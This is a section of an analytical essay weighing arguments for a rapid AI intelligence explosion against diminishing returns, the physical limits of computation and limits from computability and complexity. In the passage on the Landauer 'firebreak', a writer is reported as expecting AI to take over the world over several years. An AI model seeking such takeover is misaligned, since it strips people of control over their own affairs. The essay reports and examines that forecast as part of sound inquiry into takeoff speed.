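A commenter on the essay questions whether progress was steady, but also quotes AI researcher Paul Christiano's observation that inventions usually have worse predecessors. Christiano's best counterexample is nuclear weapons, where there were specific physical reasons for a jump, such as the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. A defender of the one-insight scenario would need a comparable reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

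The essay goes too far in calling all of Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff "fundamentally circular". Bostrom also argues that the gap between a very stupid and a very clever person, though it looks large to people, may be small on the scale of possible intelligence, so an AI might cross it quickly. The essay objects that the size of the gap implies nothing about how long it would take to cross. The same commenter replies that any useful measure of distance should be at least loosely related to the time needed to cover it. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that an AI would cross it quickly, but the argument doesn't assume that it would.

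### Thorstad's evidence on diminishing returns

The missing evidence matters more if there are positive reasons to expect slow growth, and Thorstad gives several. The main one is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that cleverer researchers cannot escape this problem, because the supply of easy ideas shrinks however clever they are.

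The obvious reply is that research can speed up even while ideas become harder to find. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, points out that AI systems' total research output may grow faster than the difficulty does. Suppose that each doubling of ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also doubles the amount of research the systems do in a month. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, progress slows down instead. Whether diminishing returns prevent an explosion therefore depends on how steep they are, which researchers can try to measure.

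Thorstad's second body of evidence is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. This holds for chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Part of this depends on the choice of scale. Players' strength in chess and Go is usually measured by Elo rating, a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead in rating means the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker one. A linear rise in rating is thus an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already warned that an argument for an explosion may succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. But Thorstad's challenge still stands, because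 anyone who predicts explosive growth in intelligence should say which measure will explode and why it matters. The commenter on *Summary* avoids the difficulty by predicting growth in the amount of research AI can do rather than in intelligence.

Thorstad also insists that fast growth must last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion. The commenter on *Summary* replies by citing the economist David Roodman's finding that world economic growth has accelerated over the very long run, so a further acceleration would not be extraordinary. Both examples are fair, and they show why we need to explain a growth record before extrapolating from it. Another participant asks why more than a few days of explosive growth would be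 necessary. The reply is that short bursts usually don't produce anything like a break in history, and that relying on one or two large leaps instead would abandon the idea of repeated self-improvement. The one-key-insight scenario does abandon that idea.

Thorstad shows that Chalmers and Bostrom gave much less reason to expect an intelligence explosion than they thought, but he doesn't show that defenders of an explosion argue in a circle.

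### When an "if" becomes a fact

A conditional argument can be sound and still mislead people who forget the condition. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes how this happens in debates about human enhancement, such as brain implants and extreme life extension. Writers begin a sentence with a possible development, but by the second half they treat it as inevitable and demand action on its consequences.

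Nordmann accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The mistake is to drop the "if" and claim that anyone who doubts such research is complicit in murder now. Nordmann contrasts this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. That warning leads people to ask whether the trend will continue and whether they can stop it, so they keep examining the "if".

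The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Someone might reason that if AI could double its own software's efficiency every month, governments would have only months to react, and conclude that governments have only months to react. The conditional may well be true, but the conclusion also needs evidence that software will improve that fast. Chalmers mostly avoids the mistake by stating the conditions in both his premises and his conclusion. Good, by contrast, moves from what a machine could do to what would "unquestionably" happen.

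Nordmann's critics reply that an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be severe enough. Chalmers similarly argues that even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. A hundred people is few enough to answer Nordmann's worry that speculation wastes scarce ethical attention. But this argument gives no reason to raise the probability above 1%.

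### The charge of faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord go further than Nordmann and compare belief in an intelligence explosion to religious faith. They allow three grounds for believing a momentous claim about something nobody has yet seen. Rationalists require a deductive argument, empiricists require direct perception of the thing itself, and fideists believe without evidence, or even against it. The Bringsjords find neither a good deductive argument for an intelligence explosion nor any direct perception of one, and conclude that believers are fideists.

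The novelist Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term "singularity" for such an event, replied that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics. Experiments can seldom settle the future of engineering either, so he recommends considering several scenarios and watching for signs of which one is coming true. He doesn't mind some of the people involved having a little faith, since entrepreneurs without any would fail less often but also produce fewer innovations.

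Vinge identifies the main weakness in the charge. The Bringsjords' three grounds leave out ordinary inference from incomplete evidence, which people use to forecast elections, epidemics and the price of solar panels. Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion are badly supported, but believing something on weak evidence is different from believing it on none, and neither is circular reasoning. The charge of faith is fair only against people who would keep their belief regardless of the evidence.

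Bringsjord and Bringsjord also argued against the prediction by observing that a sharp toddler used natural language far better than any machine. That was reasonable when they wrote it, more than a decade ago, but machines can now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Someone who therefore thinks an explosion is more likely may be inferring too much, but they are responding to evidence.

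## Testing the argument against the physical limits of computing

An argument can avoid circularity and still fail because what it predicts is physically impossible. Every program runs on a machine that uses energy, takes up space and gives off heat, and known physics limits how much such a machine can calculate. If today's chips were already close to those limits, a critic could fairly say that much more powerful hardware would need undiscovered physics.

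### The limits that known physics sets

The limit that comes up most often in this debate concerns heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, releases at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of energy, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd explains why there has to be a minimum. An isolated physical system never loses information, so an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it ends up in the random motion of molecules, it has become heat.

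The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 0, so nobody can work out the inputs from an output of 0. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1, which a second NOT gate can undo, so in principle it need not release any heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations, which lose no information, are enough for any computation. A reversible computer could therefore beat the limit, but practically all computers today are irreversible.

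Energy also limits speed. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible energy needs at least

*t* = π*ħ*/2*E*

to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the old one. Here *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. *Quantum Speed Limits for General Physical Processes* (2014) adds the conditions: the system must start in a definite quantum state, and the forces acting on it must not change with time.

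A computer that devotes energy *E* to computing can perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second, or about 6 × 10³³ per joule. Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that devoted the energy equivalent of its whole mass to computing could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Real laptops are much slower because almost all of their energy stays in the mass of their parts, and because they use billions of electrons to store each bit. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach these limits, though small quantum computers already flip single bits as fast as the theory allows.

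No signal can travel faster than light. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that trains and runs most AI models, runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. Light travels only 16 centimetres per cycle, as Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. A one-way message between two chips 100 metres apart in a data centre takes at least 330 nanoseconds, or about 600 cycles. Such delays slow down work in which each step depends on the last, but they hardly affect copies of a program that work on separate problems. Even with these delays, machines send signals far faster than brains do. The fastest nerve signals take a millisecond to cross ten centimetres of brain, while light travels 300 kilometres in that time.

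Finally, a mass *M* collapses into a black hole if it is squeezed inside a sphere of radius 2*GM*/*c*², where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant. For the Earth's mass, that radius is about nine millimetres.

### How far an AI chip is from the Landauer limit

An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, each one an addition or multiplication of 16-bit numbers. The energy per operation is

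700 / 10¹⁵ = 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules

and dividing that by the Landauer limit gives

(7 × 10⁻¹³) / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁸

The chip therefore uses about 240 million times as much energy per operation as the minimum needed to erase one bit. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists a peak of about 4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule for Nvidia's newer B200, which still uses some 90 million times the minimum per operation. The Rubin chips of 2026 are not clearly more efficient individually, because their power consumption has risen along with their speed. According to Sharma, their advantage comes mostly from faster memory and better links between chips.

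A single operation erases far more than one bit, because even a simple multiplication takes many gates and most gates lose information. It therefore doesn't follow that engineers could make an H100 240 million times more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimate that a multiplier for 4-bit numbers needs at least 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation. A 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for every 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. If a tenth of those switch in each operation, and each switch erases one bit, the chip uses only about 16,000 times the minimum energy.

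Each switch also needs more than the Landauer energy. At that energy, random heat would flip a bit almost half the time, so Ho and colleagues assume between 10 and 350 times as much. The wires use even more energy. Sending a signal along a wire requires charging it, and the charge needed per centimetre at a given voltage has barely changed in over a decade. Fetching a bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, roughly seven times what an H100 uses for an average operation. This is practical only because chips use each number many times after fetching it.

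Taking all of this into account, Ho and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that conventional chips will improve on the H100 by no more than a factor of 207. Their uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be between 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

| What each operation has to pay for | H100's energy use, as a multiple of that minimum |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit | 240 million |
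| Erasing one bit in every transistor that switches | 16,000 |
| Reliable switches and wires in a highly optimised conventional chip | about 200 |

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic. It puts the minimum energy for conventional chips at around 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, only seven times less than the H100 uses, and argues that going lower will require fundamentally new devices. But that minimum depends on what counts as an operation. By Sharma's figures, a Rubin chip at its peak uses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for a 4-bit operation, which is below that minimum. AI models often work well with such low-precision numbers, so the minimum can't apply to all the arithmetic they need.

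Engineers have also got round apparent limits without new physics. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives the example of printing circuits with 193-nanometre light. A standard formula implies that this light cannot print features smaller than about 69 nanometres, but engineers used it for several generations of finer chips, partly by distorting the printing pattern so that it blurred into the right shape. Markov is less hopeful about reversible computing. Some superconducting circuits, cooled to four degrees above absolute zero, have run below the Landauer limit, but they apparently don't scale up. Conventional chips also lose 30–60% of their energy in wires and signal boosters, and reversible logic would not save that energy.

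The lack of progress in reversible computing may partly reflect a lack of effort. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who works in the field, estimates that it had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for ordinary computing. Known physics allows large reversible computers, as it does the antimatter bomb, but nobody has built either.

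All these figures describe energy per operation, whereas better software mainly reduces the number of operations. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, calculate that a language model uses about 1.8 joules per token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. That is 5 × 10¹⁹ times the Landauer limit for the 12 bits they assign to a token. Most of this ratio comes from the roughly 10¹² operations it takes to produce a token, not from inefficient chips. None of the limits above sets a minimum number of operations. A program that needed a tenth as many would use about a tenth of the energy on the same chip, however close that chip was to its physical limits.

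### Whether the brain is already near the limit

*contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain falls half a million times short of the thermodynamic limit. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that a machine could do the brain's work with far less computation. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length about AI and neuroscience, thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about the limit that matters.

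In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the speed of takeoff depends partly on how close the brain is to the practical limits of computing. If the brain is a million times less efficient than the best practical computer, then when machines first match it, hardware will still have about twenty years of improvement left at the historical pace. An intelligence explosion could compress those years into a much shorter time. If the brain is instead near the practical limit, machines that match it will already have used up most of the possible improvement, and takeoff should be slower.

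Cannell allows about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) for each reliable switch, roughly 50 times the Landauer limit. He estimates the energy a wire uses by treating it as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses a similar amount of energy to pass the bit on. The result is close to what wires on real chips use. The same method gives about one watt for the brain's wiring, and Cannell adds between 0.1 and 1 watt for the calculations in the synapses, the connections between neurons. Since the whole brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, he concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit.

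This would also explain why brains are slow. Cannell calculates that a machine with the brain's size and wiring would need about 10 megawatts to run at a billion cycles a second, and would be much hotter than the surface of the sun.

DaemonicSigil's *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the estimate. Storing a bit reliably does take extra energy, but a machine could in principle recover most of it when erasing the bit. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell assumes that multiplying two 8-bit numbers the way the brain does takes thousands of electronvolts, but DaemonicSigil puts the thermodynamic minimum for a digital multiplication at less than 0.32 electronvolts.

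Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. DaemonicSigil's complaint is that engineering judgments are less certain than the laws of thermodynamics. An argument that depends on superconducting wires being impractical should not be presented as if it followed from those laws, because a future inventor might make the wires practical.

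Cannell helped fund a prize for the best technical criticism of his estimate. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser, who had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view, decided that the tile model "seems likely invalid". Using a test suggested by Ege Erdil, one of the researchers behind the chip estimate above, a contestant calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could carry 160 billion bits a second while losing about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than Cannell's lower bound. Steven Byrnes, another winner, objected that the voltage in a short wire rises almost everywhere at once, so there is no row of separate bits for the wire to copy. The coaxial cable example shows that Cannell's bound is not a law of nature, although such a cable is much too thick to put on a chip.

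The grant-maker Open Philanthropy interviewed physicists who also doubted that the brain is near the Landauer limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert notes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre. *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) makes a similar point about the nerves that carry a signal to kick a leg. But Cannell could accept both observations, because they concern the absolute limit and he is writing about practical, irreversible machines.

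Cannell's practical conclusion may be roughly right even though his derivation is probably wrong. Sharma's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁶ operations a second, which at 20 watts means 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues' middle estimate for the best possible conventional chip is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about nine times as many. Their method is completely different from Cannell's, but it also limits conventional chips to only about ten times the brain's efficiency. The agreement is loose, because estimates of the brain's computation vary by a factor of ten in each direction.

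Yudkowsky's number could also be right as a claim about thermodynamics. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, as Cannell assumes in his reply to Yudkowsky, each operation uses about 600,000 electronvolts. A millionfold improvement would reduce that to 0.6 electronvolts, which is too little for a conventional chip to perform a multiplication reliably but still above DaemonicSigil's theoretical minimum. Closing the whole gap would therefore require reversible or other exotic hardware, but not new physics.

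### Why energy per operation may be the wrong measure

Other critics questioned whether energy per operation was a useful measure of an AI. One commenter asked who would care if a machine used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann, provided it was cleverer than him in every way and thought a thousand times faster. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* expected the first step to be algorithms as capable as the brain, rather than hardware as efficient as the brain.

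The cost of electricity supports them. A machine that did one person's thinking with a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. Powering it would cost two dollars an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate Ho and colleagues use for American industry. This is much less than a researcher's wage. Ho and colleagues also estimate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, compared with a purchase price of $30,000 in 2023.

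Cannell accepts that energy would not constrain early human-level AI much, but thinks it would constrain a superintelligence. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he calculates that 5 terawatts, his figure for all the power the world produces, could run only 250 million machines at 20 kilowatts each. Sharma reaches two billion by counting all the energy people use, including fuel for cars and heating, and allowing 10 kilowatts per brain-equivalent. Either number would severely limit a civilisation of machines, but even 1% of the smaller one would provide 2.5 million AI researchers.

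Cannell's physical calculations can rule out a sudden millionfold leap from conventional hardware, but they provide almost no evidence about one from algorithms. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post pointed out that Yudkowsky never expected an AI to improve the thermodynamic efficiency of its chips by rewriting its code. Cannell answered that a leap of many orders of magnitude has to come from some combination of hardware and software, and that he considers the brain reasonably efficient in both. He expects little from better software partly because evolution arrived at similar neural designs in several distant lineages, but he calls this part of his case "softer and less quantitative".

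### The Landauer limit as a firebreak

In another online discussion, one writer called the Landauer limit a "firebreak" against fast takeoff. The writer argued from the Chinchilla scaling laws, a measured relationship between a language model's performance, its size and its training data. An AI that followed those laws would need much more compute, and therefore much more energy, to become much more intelligent. It could not get that energy in minutes, hours or weeks, because power stations take time to build. The writer still expected AI to take over the world, but over several years. They conceded that practical reversible or quantum computers would remove the firebreak, but doubted that these would arrive before 2100.

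Gwern, who had also debated Kruel, replied that physical limits are too remote to be useful here. Multiplying Lloyd's figure for a kilogram by the mass of the Earth gives about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations a second, while the best supercomputer of the time performed about 10¹⁸. Gwern asked what a machine running at the physical limit could do that one ten billion times slower could not, and how anyone would know. Gwern added that if the limits only stretched a takeoff from a day to a week, it would still be an intelligence explosion.

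The writer fairly replied that Gwern had used the wrong limit. Lloyd's figure comes from the Margolus–Levitin bound, whereas the firebreak concerned ordinary irreversible computers, which the Landauer limit restricts far more. But the reply doesn't rescue the firebreak. An H100 uses thousands of times the Landauer minimum even if every transistor that switches erases a bit, so the Landauer limit is not what makes today's AI expensive to run. An AI would run short of energy because real chips are inefficient and power stations are slow to build, even if the Landauer limit were zero.

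The argument also depends on a fixed relationship between compute and intelligence. Another commenter objected that the scaling laws describe one method of machine learning and that an AI might design a method that scales better. A software intelligence explosion would involve this kind of improvement. The firebreak could slow an AI only if its progress required more electricity.

### What the limits do rule out

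In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist and AI researcher Dan Roberts asks what would happen if an AI kept adding GPUs forever. Doubling the number of servers doubles their mass but increases the radius of the ball they form by only about 26%, so a big enough ball collapses into a black hole. Roberts puts the threshold at roughly 10³⁷ GPUs, which, at the weight he gives for a server, would have about 80 million times the mass of the sun. Training GPT-4, a leading language model when Roberts wrote, took on the order of 10⁴ GPUs.

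Other limits would apply long before that. Roberts expects silicon transistors to shrink by only another factor of four before heat causes too many errors. As a data centre spreads out, the typical distance between its chips grows with the square root of its area, and so does the delay between them. Money would run out even sooner. When Roberts was writing, supercomputers for training the best models cost about $100 million. Roberts thought the United States would probably spend at most $100 billion to $1 trillion, which left room for only a few more tenfold increases. Companies have since made much of that increase. Sharma describes AI consortia worth hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026.

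Roberts concludes that the cycle of self-improvement "will stop". This rules out an AI that could do anything logic permits, and any prediction that takes the mathematics of an explosion literally, such as the version of Bostrom's equation in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. But Roberts sees no clear sign that physical limits on scale would stop AI from reasoning and doing science, since people do both without any GPUs. He says the physical limits probably don't matter in practice for anyone who thinks of AI as a technology, even an incredibly transformative one.

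The different routes to a takeoff therefore need quite different things.

| Route to much more capable AI | Hardware it needs | Undiscovered physics? |
|---|---|---|
| Better software on existing chips | None that nobody has built | No |
| Many more chips of the present kind | More chip factories and power stations | No |
| Conventional chips up to about 200 times as efficient | Chips that nobody has built, using familiar technology | No |
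| Efficiency far beyond that | Reversible or other exotic computers that nobody has built at a useful scale | No, but it may never be practical |
| Unlimited computing in a limited space, or signals faster than light | Nothing that present theory describes | Yes |

The routes also differ in speed. New chips take months or years to arrive, so a takeoff lasting hours or days would end before any were ready, unless an AI could manufacture them radically faster. Otherwise, the takeoff would have to rely on better software or on taking over chips that other people were already using. A takeoff lasting several years could use the first three routes together.

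## Testing whether greater intelligence needs more than ordinary computation

A few writers believe that intelligence involves something no program can carry out. If they are right, neither better chips nor better programs would help, and the faster-than-light objection succeeds, because a software intelligence explosion would need a step beyond present computing, and perhaps beyond present physics. Others make the milder claim that a program could do everything intelligence requires in principle, but that the work would grow so steeply that progress would stall.

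### What an ordinary computer can compute

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape. A finite table of rules determines which symbol the machine writes at each step, which way it moves and which state it enters next. With enough time, a Turing machine can compute anything that a laptop or a data centre full of GPUs can.

There are well-defined problems that none of these machines can solve. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H always gave the correct answer. Somebody could then write a program D that applies H to D itself and does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist.

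The same difficulty appears in the busy beaver numbers. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with *n* states can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. Anyone who knew BB(*n*) could tell whether a machine of that size ever stops by running it for that many steps. Therefore, no program can compute BB(*n*) for every *n*. Mathematicians did not establish BB(5), which is 47,176,870, until 2024. In *Podcast about the Topic*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle BB(230), a result reached after a series of AI-assisted improvements.

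A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that could answer such questions, for instance by completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) considers such machines possible in theory but impossible to build in practice. Quantum computers can solve certain problems much faster, but they are not hypercomputers, because a Turing machine could eventually solve the same problems.

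### Penrose's argument for new physics in the brain

The physicist Roger Penrose argues in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human understanding isn't computable and depends on undiscovered physics. He starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof that is free of contradictions and strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that is true exactly when those rules cannot prove it. A proof of G would lead to a contradiction, so the rules cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

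Penrose holds that a mathematician can see this, and so knows a truth that the rules cannot prove. The same reasoning applies to any set of rules a computer might follow, so he concludes that no computer can have a mathematician's understanding. He also thinks a computer could simulate all the known laws of physics, and so infers that the brain must use an unknown one. He expects to find it in a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he suggests that the effect takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

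The argument works only if the mathematician knows the rules are free of contradictions. Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true if the rules are free of contradictions, and a computer can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. A mathematician may have good grounds for believing that a short list of axioms contains no contradictions, but nobody would have such grounds for the enormous set of rules that would describe a whole human brain, especially since mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. Chalmers also thinks arguments of this kind fail.

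Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, points out that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that thinking isn't computable. No such argument is generally accepted, unlike the proof that the halting problem isn't computable. The lack of an accepted proof doesn't show that thinking is computable, and Rapaport claims only that there is no known logical reason to expect AI to fail.

The proposed physics is also in doubt. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states in microtubules would lose coherence within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues dispute his assumptions and calculate much longer times.

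Penrose chose mathematics as his example of something computers lack the understanding to do, and ordinary computers have since become very good at it. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes a week in November 2026 in which proofs of several famous conjectures followed Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Penrose could answer that a machine can find such proofs by following fixed rules, and never has to see beyond them as a person does with G. That is fair, but software research doesn't require seeing beyond the rules either, since an AI can test a new training method. To rule out a software intelligence explosion, Penrose would also need the premise that improving AI depends on the part of human understanding that no computer can have.

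### Bringsjord's argument from classes of machine

Selmer Bringsjord, who also made the charge of faith, offers a different argument in *Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012). He sorts machines into classes by what they can compute. Turing machines are in class M2, and hypercomputers are in a higher class, M3. A machine in M2 can never create one in M3. AI that starts in M2 must therefore stay there, and he concludes that it can never become vastly superhuman. He also argues that people are in M3, which would mean that AI can't even match them.

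The first argument works only if a vastly superhuman AI must belong to M3. Chalmers sees no reason to believe this. If people are in M2, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and their intelligence differs enormously. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was close to the highest intelligence possible in M2.

Two chess programs on one computer show how widely ability can vary within a class of computation. Suppose the computer can examine a million positions a second and has three minutes for each move, so it can examine 180 million positions per move. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves. The first program examines every possible sequence of moves. Looking five moves ahead, counting both players' moves, requires examining 35⁵, or about 53 million, positions. Looking six moves ahead would require about 1.8 billion, so the program has to stop at five.

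The second program uses alpha-beta pruning, which skips any sequence that provably cannot affect the program's choice. If it examines the most promising moves first, it needs only about 2 × 35⁵, or 105 million, positions to search ten moves ahead. Both programs are in M2, and either could play perfect chess with unlimited time. But the second searches twice as far ahead in the same three minutes, without a new chip or new physics.

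Bringsjord's second argument assumes that people are hypercomputers, and Chalmers finds little reason to accept this. The history of work on the busy beaver numbers suggests that they aren't. Mathematicians have studied these numbers since the 1960s, and needed decades and a lot of computing to settle the five-state case. If people have a power that Turing machines lack, it should be most useful for this kind of problem, yet it has helped surprisingly little.

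Chalmers adds that computability theory rules out such creation only when a machine uses nothing but its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an AI in M2 might learn to manipulate them and build a hypercomputer. This answers Bringsjord's claim about AI in general, but it doesn't defend a *software* intelligence explosion. The AI would need new hardware based on undiscovered physics, so the faster-than-light objection would be right in that case.

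Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can build a perfect mathematical model of the human brain and nervous system, so general AI is impossible. Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only that present mathematical techniques can't produce such a model in practice. He adds that AI may not need a perfect model. The two chess programs, for example, don't model a grandmaster's brain.

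### Hard problems and runaway growth

A computable problem can still take far too long to solve. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes much longer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as anything in NP. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different trips.

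If P and NP are the same, all NP problems have fast solutions. Most experts think they differ. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved in late November. That same week, however, Aaronson wrote that a proof that they differ was "not far".

The writer Ramez Naam doubts runaway growth because many real problems get steeply harder as they grow. Computational chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, yet their problems remain hard. Naam suspects designing intelligence is similar. One of his models assumes that creating a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*² units of work, and that a designer of intelligence 1 can create a successor of intelligence 2. That successor does twice as much work in the same time, which is enough to create one of intelligence 2√2, or about 2.83. The next three generations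 reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, and the series never passes 4.

The ceiling comes from an odd assumption, which is that every generation starts again from nothing. Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI could simply copy itself and so begin with a successor as intelligent as it is. If the work of earlier generations accumulates, the same *N*² rule gives

d(*N*²)/d*t* = *N*, and therefore d*N*/d*t* = 1/2

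Intelligence now rises steadily without a ceiling, but it doesn't explode. Progress speeds up if the work needed grows as a power of *N* smaller than 2, and slows down if the power is larger. Naam's conclusion that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway is therefore wrong once knowledge accumulates. But if difficulty grows exponentially, as he thinks quite possible, progress slows to a crawl in both versions.

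Complexity theory can't be used to determine which exponent is correct, because its theorems concern problems with a definite size, such as the number of cities on a route, and nobody has defined the size of the problem "design a better AI". Naam's exponents come from an analogy with chemistry, so researchers would have to measure the real one.

Gwern also disputes a broader version of the argument, which holds that most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so even the best AI could solve only slightly larger problems than people can and would gain little from doing so. Gwern first replies that people rarely need a perfect answer to the hardest possible case. For example, by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

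An OpenAI model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 limits this reply. The theorem implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a good approximation is NP-hard. In the problem at the centre of the conjecture, 99% of a set of simple equations can be satisfied at once, yet finding a solution that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard. Like most such results, the theorem is about the worst cases, so it doesn't make it any harder to plan the routes that delivery companies use every day.

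The next reply is that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Two programs' running times can grow equally steeply with problem size while one program runs a million times faster. The benefit of that speed depends on how the work grows. If the work grows as the square of the problem size, the faster program can handle problems a thousand times as large in the same time. If the work doubles with each additional item, it can handle only about 20 more items.

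Neglecting constant factors can also make a theoretical advance look more useful than it is. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 by finding a faster method. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that this method just tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far too many for any computer to store.

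Some theorems apply directly to AI software. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about *n*³ steps for tables with *n* rows and columns. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best possible exponent is 9/4. For very large tables, having ten times as many rows and columns therefore requires about 180 times as many steps, rather than 1,000. An AI could still reduce the computation by designing a network that needs fewer multiplications.

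Gwern also argues that engineers can often change the problem, as when they paint lines on a warehouse floor so that robots don't need to see as well as people. Another of Gwern's replies is that a small advantage can have a large effect if it recurs. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen's highest Elo rating was about 2882, while the program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016. Komodo should score about 94% against him. If every game had a winner, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

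Finally, Gwern suggests that an AI facing steep difficulty could use more hardware. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI will never surpass people by much, but it doesn't help defend the idea of an explosion driven by software alone.

### What quantum computers cannot add

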